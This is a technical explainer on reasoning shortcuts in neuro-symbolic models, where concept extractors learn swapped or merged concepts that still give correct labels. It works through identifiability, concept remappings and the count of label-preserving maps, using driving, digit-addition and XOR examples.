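# Reasoning shortcuts as concept remappings that leave the data distribution unchanged

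## Models that learn concepts from labels alone

A neuro-symbolic predictor combines a neural network with a set of logical rules. The network estimates which human-readable properties are present in a raw input, such as a photograph, and the rules turn those properties into a decision. The design appeals to engineers for uses such as driving, because the rules can encode traffic law and a person can check which properties led to a decision. Both advantages depend on the properties meaning what their names suggest, which the usual way of training does not guarantee. A model can give the correct decision on every input even though the property named "red light" actually indicates pedestrians. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

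### The parts of a predictor

The properties are called *concepts*. Each concept is a variable with finitely many values, and a concept vector $c$ assigns a value to every concept. The decision is called the *label*, $y$. The *prior knowledge*, $K$, is a logical formula that relates concepts to labels. The designer writes it in advance, and the theory assumes that it is correct. The model uses two components to map the input $x$ to a label. The *concept extractor*, $f$, is a neural network that maps $x$ to a probability distribution $p(c \mid x)$ over concept vectors. The *inference layer*, $\beta$, maps concepts to labels according to $K$.

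A small driving task makes this concrete. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview published in July 2026, use a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. The model must decide whether the car may go. Two yes-or-no concepts matter, "red light" and "pedestrian", and the rule is that the car stops if either is present and goes otherwise. (Their version has a third concept, "green light", which the rule ignores.)

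Suppose that for one image the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The inference layer finds the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all concept vectors that are consistent with it:

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c \,:\, (c,\,y)\, \models\, K} p(c \mid x)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". The formula holds in this form when the rules give exactly one label to each concept vector, as they do here. Three concept vectors, written as (red light, pedestrian), lead to "stop": (1,0) with probability 0.72, (1,1) with 0.18 and (0,1) with 0.02. The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.92, and the probability of "go" is 0.08.

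Training adjusts the extractor's weights to maximise the average of $\log p(y \mid x; K)$ over pairs of inputs and labels, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. Nobody marks which images contain a red light or a pedestrian, because annotating every concept is expensive. The concepts are therefore *latent*, meaning that their values must be inferred, and the training objective evaluates only the label that follows from them.

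Swapping the two estimates, so that "red light" gets 0.2 and "pedestrian" gets 0.9, leaves the probability of "stop" at 0.92. The two extractors therefore score equally on the training objective.

Learning from labels alone can even entrench a mistake. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) describes a game whose rule has the same form as the driving task's, in which a player wins if a ball drawn from an urn is red or if at least one of two coins shows heads. A network must learn to recognise heads from wins and losses. When the network gives the coins heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the gradient of the winning probability is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second. In the driving task, if the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, the gradients are 0.8 and 0.1. A "stop" label therefore has the strongest upward effect on the concept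 the network already considers more probable. If the image shows a pedestrian and no light, that is the wrong concept. Images labelled "go" lower both probabilities, which teaches the network to ignore trees and parked cars but not to tell pedestrians from red lights.

### Perfect labels and a dangerous ambulance

A trained model can swap the two concepts, outputting "red light" for every pedestrian and "pedestrian" for every red light. It still predicts every label correctly because swapping the concepts never changes the rule's outcome.

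The confusion starts to matter when somebody reuses the extractor with other rules. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine installing it in an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, when only a pedestrian should make it stop. The table shows what the confused model does in all four possible scenes, with concept vectors again in the order (red light, pedestrian).

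| True concepts | Correct label | Learned concepts | Model's label | Correct ambulance action | Model's ambulance action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | go | (0,0) | go | go | go |
| (0,1) | stop | (1,0) | stop | stop | **go** |
| (1,0) | stop | (0,1) | stop | go | **stop** |
| (1,1) | stop | (1,1) | stop | stop | stop |

In the second row, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian, and in the third, it waits at a red light with nobody on the road. The engineers could not have foreseen either failure from the car's record, because the model made no errors there.

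Swapping the two concepts completely is only one possible confusion. Another model might output "red light" whenever a pedestrian or a red light is present, and never output "pedestrian". This model also labels every driving scene correctly, but if it drove an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, it would never stop, even for pedestrians.

More data of the same kind would not help. The four rows are all the scenes these concepts can describe, so even if a training set includes all four and has no labelling errors, the confused model fits it as well as the correct one does.

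A shortcut can also cause harm without reuse. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, the confused model's explanation would cite a red light. An engineer who formally verified the property "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian" would be checking a statement about red lights, because that is what the learned concept means here. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues is clear that a shortcut does no damage when the model is needed only for accurate, rule-abiding labels on familiar data. The harm is limited to uses that rely on what the concepts mean, but those uses are much of the reason for building such a model.

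### Four ways of using the rules

Changing the design of the inference layer may not remove the problem. Research on reasoning shortcuts has concentrated on four architectures, which apply the rules in quite different ways.

DeepProbLog, the programming language that Manhaeve and colleagues introduced, computes the sum given above. It first compiles the rules into a compact circuit, because the number of concept vectors can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

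The Semantic Loss is a penalty added to a standard training loss. The network predicts both concepts and labels by itself, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to concept vectors consistent with the correct label under the rules. The rules are used only during training, so later predictions may violate them.

Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Training increases how well the predicted concepts and the correct label together satisfy the rules. At test time the model takes the most probable concept vector and selects the label that fits it best.

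Abductive Learning works backwards from the label to the concepts. It takes the concept vectors that give the correct label under the rules, picks the one closest to the network's current prediction, and trains the network on that vector as if it were a human annotation.

These methods can learn differently when the extractor spreads its probability over several vectors, because they can then produce different label probabilities. The differences disappear when the extractor puts all its probability on one vector. For example, suppose the confused extractor outputs (1,0) for an image of a pedestrian. DeepProbLog gives "stop" a probability of 1, the Semantic Loss is zero, and the fuzzy rule is fully satisfied. Abductive Learning searches for the nearest vector that leads to "stop", finds the one the network predicted, and uses that incorrect vector as the training target. All four objectives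 are already at their best possible value, so none of them pushes the network to change. This supports the 2023 view of Marconato and colleagues that reasoning shortcuts are mainly a property of the prior knowledge and carry over from one architecture to another.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call the missing property *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data and the assumptions made together determine it uniquely. The definition assumes unlimited data, so it excludes errors that come from small samples.

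Suppose a customer buys one coffee and one cake at the same café every morning and pays 7 euros in total. The total is identifiable from her receipts, but the price of the coffee is not, because the coffee could cost 3 euros and the cake 4, or the coffee 2 and the cake 5. Even a thousand of these receipts wouldn't help. A single receipt for a different purchase, such as two coffees and a cake, would determine both prices.

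For a neuro-symbolic predictor, the true concept extractor may not be the only one that attains maximum likelihood. Other extractors also attain it in the driving task and in a small arithmetic example from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues. In that example, a model is given pairs of images of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum, and classifies each image separately. The training set has two examples: a 4 with a 5, labelled 9, and a 3 with a 2, labelled 5. These give two equations for four unknowns, so more than one reading fits. Reading the digits correctly fits both labels, but so does reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

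More sums in the arithmetic example, like a third item on a receipt, would add equations and narrow down the possible readings. But the driving task's list of scenes is already complete, so separating the two concepts requires something other than more scenes with stop-or-go labels.

This also distinguishes reasoning shortcuts from the shortcuts that machine-learning researchers discuss more often, in which a classifier relies on a spurious feature of the input. For example, a classifier may recognise cows by the grass behind them because nearly every cow in the training set stood in a field. It then mislabels a cow on a beach, and adding enough cows on beaches to the training set fixes the problem. The confused driving model, by contrast, may well be looking at the right parts of the image. It can separate pedestrians from red lights without error but swap their names, and its label will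 still be correct on every image from the ordinary driving task. Marconato and colleagues found in their 2023 experiments that reasoning shortcuts arise even when the dataset is large and unbiased. The same model can have both faults.

### Early observations

Researchers saw this problem in experiments before anyone had a theory of it. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) describes a task with three images of digits in which the third digit is the sum of the first two. The network received no numbers, only the information that the sum was right. It quickly learned to read every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 is a valid solution. The remedy was an extra training term that penalises the network for giving the same answer for every image. At a weight of 2 the network still collapsed, at 4 it sometimes learned the digits, and at 8 it did so consistently.

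In another experiment in the same paper, closer to the driving example, each image showed two coins and was labelled with whether they lay the same way up. Two networks each had to classify one coin as heads or tails. These labels don't determine which network classifies which coin or which side counts as heads, so four solutions fit them equally well. Across 100 runs, 56% found no solution, 11% found the intended one and 33% found one of the others. Three in four of the runs that solved the task had therefore learned the wrong concepts, the same proportion as choosing among the four solutions at random would give. Adding ten examples that were also labelled with the side of one coin raised the share of runs that found the intended solution to 92%.

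SATNet is a neural-network layer that learns logical rules from examples instead of being given them. Its creators had reported that it could solve Sudoku puzzles from images of the digits. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023, though others cite the paper from 2020 onwards) found that the training code leaked the identities of the printed digits to the network. Without the leak, accuracy on the image version fell to 0%. They traced the failure to the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a symbol comes to stand for something perceived. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists this result among early observations of reasoning shortcuts, but it fits only loosely, because SATNet got both the digits and the Sudoku solutions wrong, whereas a reasoning shortcut produces correct answers from wrong concepts.

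The follow-up, *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021), is a closer example. It first sorted the digit images into nine groups by appearance, without any labels. The groups were largely correct, but it was unknown which digit each one represented, so the network's code for the digits matched the true one only up to a permutation. The rules of Sudoku can't determine this permutation, because swapping all the 3s and 7s in a valid grid leaves it valid. The same kind of symmetry makes pedestrians and red lights interchangeable in the driving task. Topan and colleagues recovered the permutation from the labels of the cells the solver had to fill in, and accuracy rose from 0% to 64.8%.

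Until 2023, the known remedies were heuristics of this sort, each fitted to one task. That year, Marconato and colleagues formally defined reasoning shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective and showed how to count them for a given task.

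## Defining a reasoning shortcut as a remapping of concepts

A model that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" still predicts every stop-or-go label correctly, and so does one that reports a red light for either one. Finding all such confusions requires first defining the correct concepts and how they produce the labels. The *ground-truth concepts*, $g$, are the true, unobserved values behind an input, and the *learned concepts*, $c$, are the values the model predicts. Both use the same vocabulary. If a photograph shows a pedestrian and no red light, then in the order (red light, pedestrian), $g = (0,1)$, and the model that swaps the concepts predicts $c = (1,0)$.

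### Where inputs, concepts and labels come from

In the 2026 overview, revised that August, Marconato and colleagues describe the data as the product of three steps. The world supplies an input $x$. A true concept extractor, $f^*$, gives the distribution of the ground-truth concepts for that input, and a true inference layer, $\beta^*$, gives the label for those concepts:

$$p^*(x, g, y) = p^*(x)\; p^*(g \mid x)\; p^*(y \mid g; K)$$

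The asterisks mark what is true of the world rather than what a model has learned. A training set contains only $x$ and $y$.

This formula assumes *completeness*, meaning that the label depends on the input only through the concepts. The driving task would violate completeness if the people who supplied the labels also stopped at stop signs, because neither of the two concepts covers stop signs. According to the overview, all theoretical work on reasoning shortcuts assumes completeness. Two further assumptions simplify the analysis.

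*Extrapolability* means that the input determines the concepts, so $f^*$ puts all its probability on one concept vector. This excludes inputs such as a foggy photograph in which a grey shape may or may not be a person.

*Determinism* means that the concepts determine the label. The driving rule satisfies it only if the rule is "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian". If a red light or a pedestrian merely implied stopping, an empty road would be compatible with both labels, and DeepProbLog would give each a probability of one half.

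Under all three assumptions, every input has exactly one correct label. Marconato and colleagues consider them satisfied in the digit-addition task and in BDD-OIA. The assumptions are more of an idealisation for BDD-OIA's dashcam photographs than for digits.

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues describe the process in the opposite direction, from concepts to image. They add a *style* variable, $s$, for everything that affects the image but not the label, such as the weather or the colour of a pedestrian's coat. A generator $\gamma$ (they call it $f$) combines the two:

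$$x = \gamma(g, s)$$

The generator must vary smoothly with the style and be invertible, meaning that the image determines both the concepts and the style. Invertibility has the same effect as extrapolability, since the part of $\gamma^{-1}$ that returns $g$ is the true extractor. Invertibility excludes scenes in which a pedestrian is completely hidden behind a van, because a scene with no pedestrian could produce the same photograph.

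The 2023 version also excludes some harmless cases. It doesn't allow two styles to produce the same image, even if the concepts are clear in that image. It also requires style to be independent of the concepts, which rules out data where pedestrians are rarer in the rain. The arguments below need neither restriction, only that $x$ determines $g$.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023), from a few months earlier, uses an even simpler version. It mentions style only in a footnote, so each concept vector produces exactly one image. It also assumes that the data are noiseless and cover every combination of concepts, and that the rule assigns every label to at least one concept vector. Later work drops the requirement that every combination occurs and instead uses the *support*, the set of ground-truth concept vectors with positive probability in the training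 distribution.

### When a predictor is optimal

A neuro-symbolic predictor has the same two-part structure as the data. Its extractor $f$ outputs a distribution over concepts, and its inference layer $\beta$ turns that into a distribution over labels. Let $\beta(c)$ be the layer's output when the extractor is certain of $c$. The theory assumes that the rules are correct, so $\beta(c) = \beta^*(c)$ for every concept vector $c$. It also assumes, for now, that the network can learn any function from inputs to concept distributions. The Semantic Loss doesn't quite fit this description, because its network predicts labels directly, but the overview still treats the description as a useful abstraction of it.

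With unlimited data, the predictor attains maximum likelihood if and only if

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta^*(f^*(x)) \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. The proof splits the expected log-likelihood into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[H\big(p^*(Y \mid x)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(Y \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_f(Y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

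The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the label is given the input, and it does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model's label distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A model therefore does best by matching the true label distribution on almost every input, which is the condition above. The true extractor does this, so the optimum is attainable.

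If extrapolability and determinism hold, the entropy is also zero, so an optimal model assigns the correct label a probability of 1. Real networks only approach this. In two of their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues kept models with a likelihood of at least 0.95 and assumed the theory approximately applied to them.

The theorem constrains the composition of $f$ and $\beta$, which is weaker than constraining $f$. This implies the *non-identifiability corollary*: if two different concept distributions give the same label distribution, and that label distribution occurs in the data, then some extractor other than $f^*$ is also optimal.

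Such an extractor is easy to construct. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the two concept distributions, and choose a ground-truth vector $g$ from an image whose correct label they both give. Since $p$ and $p'$ differ, at least one of them does not put all its probability on $g$. Let the new extractor output such a distribution for every image with vector $g$ and copy $f^*$ on all others. Every label stays the same, so the new extractor is also optimal. In the driving task, it could output (1,0) for every image of a pedestrian without a red light and the correct concepts for all other images.

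Only (0,0) leads to "go", so an optimal extractor must output (0,0) on almost every "go" image. On "stop" images, it may spread its probability over the three "stop" vectors in any way, and differently for each image.

### Averaging an extractor into a map between concepts

There are infinitely many extractors, and they are functions on images, which makes them hard to list. The concept vectors are few. The theory therefore summarises an extractor by its average output on all inputs that share a ground-truth vector:

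$$\alpha_f(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(X \mid g)}\big[f(x)\big]$$

The result is a *concept remapping*, which gives a distribution over learned vectors for each ground-truth vector. For example, suppose a model outputs (0,1) for 70% of the images of a lone pedestrian and (1,0) for the other 30%. Then $\alpha_f(0,1)$ puts 0.7 on (0,1) and 0.3 on (1,0).

We can write $\alpha_f$ as a confusion matrix, with a row for each true vector and a column for each learned one, and estimate it from annotated images. Marconato and colleagues plotted such matrices in 2023 for DeepProbLog on the full BDD-OIA task, which has 21 concepts. For certain labels, the model mapped every true vector to a single learned one. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale of 0 to 100, was 71.4 for labels and 39.4 for concepts. The label score is well below the optimum, so the exact theory describes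 this model only loosely. The estimate also depends on the annotations, and in many images annotators had marked the concepts that justify a left turn as absent.

To see which remappings an optimal predictor can have, take a vector $g$ in the support. Every input with this vector has the correct label distribution $\beta^*(g)$. If the predictor is optimal, then $\beta(f(x)) = \beta^*(g)$ for almost every such input, and averaging over these inputs gives

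$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(X \mid g)}\big[\beta(f(x))\big] = \beta^*(g)$$

The next step needs $\beta$ to be *linear*. This means that its output for a distribution $p$ over concept vectors is the weighted average of its outputs for the individual vectors:

$$\beta(p) = \sum_c p(c)\,\beta(c)$$

DeepProbLog's inference layer has this form, because it adds up the probabilities of the concept vectors that lead to each label. With a linear layer, averaging the outputs gives the same result as applying the layer to the averaged input. The left-hand side therefore becomes $\beta(\alpha_f(g))$, and the condition is

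$$\beta(\alpha_f(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the support}$$

or $\beta \circ \alpha_f = \beta^*$ for short. A remapping that satisfies it is *label-preserving*. Let the *label class* $C_y$ be the set of concept vectors from which the rules infer label $y$. A remapping is label-preserving if it keeps all the probability of each supported vector inside that vector's own label class. In the driving task, (0,0) must stay where it is, while the three "stop" vectors may go anywhere among themselves.

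Conversely, suppose the remapping is label-preserving, and let $y$ be the correct label for $g$. Then the model's probability of $y$, averaged over all inputs with vector $g$, is 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, the probability must be 1 on almost every one of these inputs, so the predictor is optimal.

This half of the argument relies on determinism. If there were also an amber light, at which drivers stop half the time and continue half the time, an extractor could read half of the amber images as red and the other half as green. Its average probability of "stop" on amber images would be the correct one half, even though it would be certain on each image and often wrong.

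Because of linearity, the probability that $\alpha_f(g)$ gives to the correct label class equals the model's average probability of the correct label on inputs with vector $g$, even when the model is imperfect. If a model gives "stop" an average probability of 0.95 on images of lone pedestrians, then its remapping puts a total of 0.95 on the three "stop" vectors and 0.05 on (0,0). The average does not determine how the 0.95 is divided among the three vectors.

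### Why the data distribution stays the same

A label-preserving remapping changes the meanings of the concepts without changing the distribution of the data. The model takes its inputs from the world, so the joint distribution it implies for inputs and labels is

$$p^*(x)\,p_f(y \mid x) = p^*(x)\,p^*(y \mid x) = p^*(x, y)$$

The first equality is the optimality condition. It means that a world in which $f$ is the true extractor and $f^*$ is the mistaken one would have the same photographs, rules and labels as ours. No statistical test on pairs of photographs and labels could determine which world produced them.

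The joint distribution of inputs and *concepts* does change. Suppose that 10% of the photographs contain a red light and 30% contain a pedestrian. The model that swaps the two reports a red light in 30% of the photographs. Someone who knew the true rates from traffic surveys would have reason to suspect the model, but the labels and rules don't contain those rates.

### How much of the extractor the average preserves

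Averaging discards detail, so two different extractors could have the same remapping. This cannot happen when the remapping is *deterministic*, meaning that it maps each ground-truth vector to exactly one learned vector. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 (as part of Lemma 1) that deterministic remappings correspond one to one with extractors that output the same vector for all inputs with the same $g$.

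The correspondence has to hold in both directions. Given a deterministic remapping $\alpha$, an extractor that produces it is

$$f(x) = \alpha(f^*(x))$$

This extractor finds the true vector of the input and outputs the vector that $\alpha$ assigns to it. Extrapolability guarantees that the extractor can find the true vector.

To show that no other extractor produces the same $\alpha$, suppose that $\alpha_f(g)$ puts all its probability on $c$. Let $\lambda$ be the share of inputs with vector $g$ on which $f$ gives $c$ a probability below 1. If $\lambda$ were positive, the average probability of $c$ over inputs with vector $g$ would also be below 1, because the remaining inputs cannot give $c$ a probability above 1 to compensate. This contradicts the assumption, so $\lambda$ is zero, and $f$ outputs $c$ with certainty on almost every input with vector $g$. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in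 Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly that the match is exact only up to sets of inputs with probability zero. The match also does not constrain what the extractor does on photographs outside the training distribution.

In the most important case, $\alpha_f$ is the identity on the support, and the same argument shows that $f(x) = f^*(x)$ for almost every training input. Errors on different images cannot cancel out, so an extractor that is correct on average is correct on almost every individual image. To show that a model has learned the right concepts for its training data, it is therefore enough to show that $\alpha_f$ is the identity on the support.

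Non-deterministic remappings are different, because many extractors can share one. Suppose that half of the images of lone pedestrians come from the day and half from the night, and that it rains in half of them. Consider three extractors:

- Extractor A outputs (0,1) by day and (1,0) at night.
- Extractor B outputs (0,1) in dry weather and (1,0) in rain.
- Extractor C gives (0,1) and (1,0) a probability of one half each on every image.

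For all three, $\alpha_f(0,1)$ puts one half on (0,1) and one half on (1,0). An engineer who saw only the remapping could not tell whether the model is confidently wrong at night, confidently wrong in rain, or always unsure. This ambiguity arises because the remapping averages over style. In the earliest setup, each concept vector has only one image, so there is nothing to average and every extractor has its own remapping.

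All of this depends on extrapolability. Suppose that no image contains a red light, 40% of the images clearly show a pedestrian, 40% clearly show an empty road, and the remaining 20% are foggy, with an even chance that a pedestrian is present. The true extractor is certain about the clear images and assigns probability 0.5 to each of (0,1) and (0,0) for the foggy ones. One in five images that contain a pedestrian is foggy, so the true extractor's remapping sends (0,1) to (0,1) with probability 0.9 and to (0,0) with probability 0.1. The correct extractor's remapping is therefore no longer the identity.

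### What changes under fuzzy logic

The rules determine an inference layer's output when the extractor is certain of one concept vector, but not when the extractor spreads probability over several. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore use $\beta$ for the layer's behaviour on single concept vectors and $\omega$ for its behaviour on distributions. Probabilistic and fuzzy logic share the same $\beta$ but differ in $\omega$.

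The difference doesn't matter for a deterministic remapping. The extractor outputs the same vector for every input with vector $g$, so averaging changes nothing and the condition $\beta \circ \alpha_f = \beta^*$ follows without linearity. Deterministic shortcuts therefore carry over between architectures.

For other remappings the derivation can fail. Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, by default compute the truth of "A or B" from the degrees of truth $a$ and $b$ as

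$$S(a, b) = a + b - ab$$

Marconato and colleagues used this formula in 2023 to construct a counterexample. In a mixture that gives (1,0) probability $\lambda$ and (0,1) probability $1-\lambda$, the degree of "red light" is $\lambda$ and the degree of "pedestrian" is $1-\lambda$, so the degree of "stop" is $1 - \lambda + \lambda^2$. This is below 1 whenever $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1, even though both vectors in the mixture lead to "stop". At $\lambda = 1/2$ it is 0.75.

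The three extractors from the pedestrian example show what this means for the theory. The table gives the value of "stop" on images of a lone pedestrian.

| Extractor | "Stop" on each image, probabilistic logic | "Stop" on each image, fuzzy logic | "Stop" from the shared remapping, fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (depends on daylight) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B (depends on rain) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C (always unsure) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

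Under probabilistic logic, all three are optimal on these images, so the remapping alone determines whether a predictor is optimal. Under fuzzy logic, A and B are optimal but C is not, although all three share a remapping, so no condition on $\alpha_f$ alone can determine optimality. The derivation fails at the step that moves the average inside $\beta$. For A, the average of the outputs is 1, but applying $\beta$ to the average gives 0.75.

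A linear layer uses the probability of each complete concept vector, so its output reflects that C gives (0,0) zero probability, whereas the fuzzy formula uses only the separate degrees of "red light" and "pedestrian", each of which is one half. The formula $a + b - ab$ is also the probability of "A or B" when the two concepts are independent. DeepProbLog would therefore also give "stop" 0.75 if its network predicted each concept independently with a probability of one half, because such a network cannot represent extractor C and puts a quarter of its probability on (0,0). Its layer would still be linear, so the condition on $\alpha_f$ would still hold, and the independence would only limit which extractors the network can learn.

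### Two definitions of a shortcut

The papers describe the same phenomenon but apply the name to different things. In March 2023, Marconato and colleagues described reasoning shortcuts as mappings from inputs to concepts. Their longer 2023 paper defines a shortcut as a concept distribution $p(C \mid X)$ that achieves the maximum likelihood on the training set but does not match the ground-truth concept distribution. In both papers, the shortcut is a property of the extractor.

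The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues splits this into two terms. An optimal predictor whose extractor differs from $f^*$ on the training inputs is a *shortcut predictor*. The term *reasoning shortcut* now refers to the map $\alpha$, which must meet three requirements:

1. It is not the identity.
2. Some extractor that the model can learn produces it.
3. It satisfies $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$ for every $g$ in the support.

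The label requirement applies only to concept vectors in the support, but a map counts as different from the identity if it changes any concept vector. A map can therefore be a reasoning shortcut even if it changes only concept vectors that never occur in training.

Suppose that no training image contains both a red light and a pedestrian, which is the concept vector (1,1). A model learns the other three vectors correctly but would output (1,0), a red light and no pedestrian, for a scene with both. It agrees with the true extractor on every training image, so it is not a shortcut predictor, but its remapping is a reasoning shortcut because it sends (1,1) to (1,0). The car would still stop in such a scene, but the ambulance that may cross red lights would drive at the pedestrian.

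The map could also send (1,1) to (0,0), and the car would then fail to stop. This would still count as a reasoning shortcut despite the wrong label, because the definition requires correct labels only on the support. The overview attributes such cases to a failure to generalise to new combinations of concepts. That is a different problem from ambiguous labels. Examples of the missing scene labelled "stop" would rule out mapping (1,1) to (0,0), but not to (1,0).

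The training distribution contains no images of (1,1) scenes, so the averaging formula cannot define $\alpha$ for (1,1) from it. The formula needs images from another source, such as the 2023 generator, which produces an image from any combination of concepts and style.

Whether this model has a shortcut under the 2023 definition depends on which inputs the concepts must match on. If they must match only on training inputs, the model has no shortcut, and the two definitions disagree. But the 2023 paper requires correct concepts to match for every $x$ in the input space, which, read literally, includes scenes absent from the training data. The overview describes the 2023 definition as one for unlimited support, where this question does not arise.

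The literal reading also makes the two definitions disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the training images cover all four concept vectors but never show snow, and the extractor is correct on every training image but swaps the two concepts in snow. The extractor then assigns the wrong concepts to some inputs, so it is a shortcut by the 2023 definition. But the remapping averages only over training images, so it is the identity, and the extractor is not a shortcut by the 2026 definition.

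Under fuzzy logic, the definitions classify extractor A differently even on the training data. If it is correct on all other images, its labels are all correct but its concepts are wrong for half of the lone pedestrians. It is therefore a shortcut by the 2023 definition and a shortcut predictor by the 2026 one. However, its remapping gives "stop" a value of 0.75 instead of 1, so the remapping fails the third requirement and is not a reasoning shortcut for that inference layer.

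These disagreements disappear when the inference layer is linear, the support contains every concept vector and the training distribution covers every kind of input. Under the three assumptions about the data, an optimal extractor then has the wrong concepts exactly when its remapping is label-preserving and not the identity. The only remaining difference is in what one counts. A single non-deterministic map can stand for infinitely many extractors, whereas a finite set of concept vectors allows only finitely many deterministic maps. A computer can check each of these deterministic maps against the rules without using any images.

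## Counting the remappings that keep every label correct

The driving task has four concept vectors, and a deterministic map can send each of them to any of the four, so there are $4^4 = 256$ maps. A map passes if the rules still give the correct label after it remaps each concept vector in the support. The maps that pass are the identity and the deterministic shortcuts, so counting them measures how ambiguous the concepts remain given the labels.

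### The counting theorem

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues write this check as a formula. The number of deterministic label-preserving maps is

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(G)} (\beta \circ \alpha)(g) = \beta(g) \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of deterministic maps that the extractor can produce, and $\mathrm{supp}(G)$ is the support of $G$. The correct label for $g$ is $\beta(g)$, and $(\beta \circ \alpha)(g)$ is the label that the rules give after $\alpha$ has replaced $g$ with another vector. The symbol $\bigwedge$ means "and", so the braces contain the single statement that the label stays correct for every $g$ in the support. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if that statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum counts the maps that keep every label correct.

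Under extrapolability and determinism, deterministic maps and extractors match one to one. So if every concept vector occurs in training, $N$ is also the number of optimal extractors that give one fixed answer for each ground-truth vector.

The identity always passes, so $N$ is at least 1 and the number of deterministic shortcuts is $N - 1$. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues subtracts the 1 in its formula, but still gives the threshold for a task to admit shortcuts as a count "greater than 1". That threshold is right for the 2023 formula, which includes the identity. The new formula excludes it, so any count above zero means that a shortcut exists.

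The difference shows in one of the overview's examples, where the label is the XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. If a single network reads both bits, the only deterministic shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The overview's formula gives exactly 1 for this task, so a reader who applied the stated threshold would wrongly conclude that the task is safe.

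### A closed form for complete data

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all concept vectors. If every concept vector occurs in training and the extractor can learn any map, then $\mathcal{A}$ contains $|\mathcal{C}|^{|\mathcal{C}|}$ maps, which is too many to check one at a time unless $\mathcal{C}$ is small.

Fortunately, the condition treats each concept vector separately. A vector $g$ with label $y$ must land somewhere in its own label class $C_y$, which gives it $|C_y|$ possible destinations, and its destination does not restrict where the other vectors may go. The class contains $|C_y|$ such vectors, so there are $|C_y|^{|C_y|}$ ways to place them all. Multiplying over the labels gives

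$$N = \prod_{y} |C_y|^{|C_y|}$$

In the driving task, three vectors lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so $N = 3^3 \cdot 1^1 = 27$. One of the 27 maps is the identity, and the other 26 are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut swaps "red light" and "pedestrian", and another maps either one to "red light".

For two-bit XOR, the vectors (0,0) and (1,1) have label 0, while (0,1) and (1,0) have label 1. Each vector can map to either vector with the same label, so there are $2^2 \cdot 2^2 = 16$ maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. With three bits, the label is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1. Each label then has four vectors, so the count is $4^4 \cdot 4^4 = 65{,}536$.

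For the sum of two digits, the 100 possible pairs fall into 19 classes. Only one pair sums to 0, two pairs sum to 1, and so on up to the ten pairs that sum to 9, after which the classes shrink again until a single pair sums to 18. The sizes 1 to 9 therefore each occur twice and the size 10 occurs once:

$$N = \big(1^1 \cdot 2^2 \cdots 9^9\big)^2 \cdot 10^{10} \approx \big(2.16 \times 10^{34}\big)^2 \cdot 10^{10} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{78}$$

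The table also includes the AND of three bits, which is 1 only when all three are 1.

| Task | Concept vectors | Vectors per label | All maps | Label-preserving maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 3, 1 | 256 | 27 |
| Two-bit XOR | 4 | 2, 2 | 256 | 16 |
| Three-bit XOR | 8 | 4, 4 | 16,777,216 | 65,536 |
| Three-bit AND | 8 | 7, 1 | 16,777,216 | 823,543 |
| Sum of two digits | 100 | 1, 2, …, 10, …, 2, 1 | $10^{200}$ | about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ |

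The count grows very quickly with the size of a class, because a class of $M$ vectors contributes a factor of $M^M$. AND has more label-preserving maps than XOR because each of its seven vectors with label 0 can map to any of the seven. For the same reason, a concept that the rules don't use adds a great deal of ambiguity. If the driving task also had the concept "green light", but the rule didn't use it, six vectors would lead to "stop" and two to "go", and the count would rise from 27 to $6^6 \cdot 2^2 = 186{,}624$.

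### Concept vectors missing from the training data

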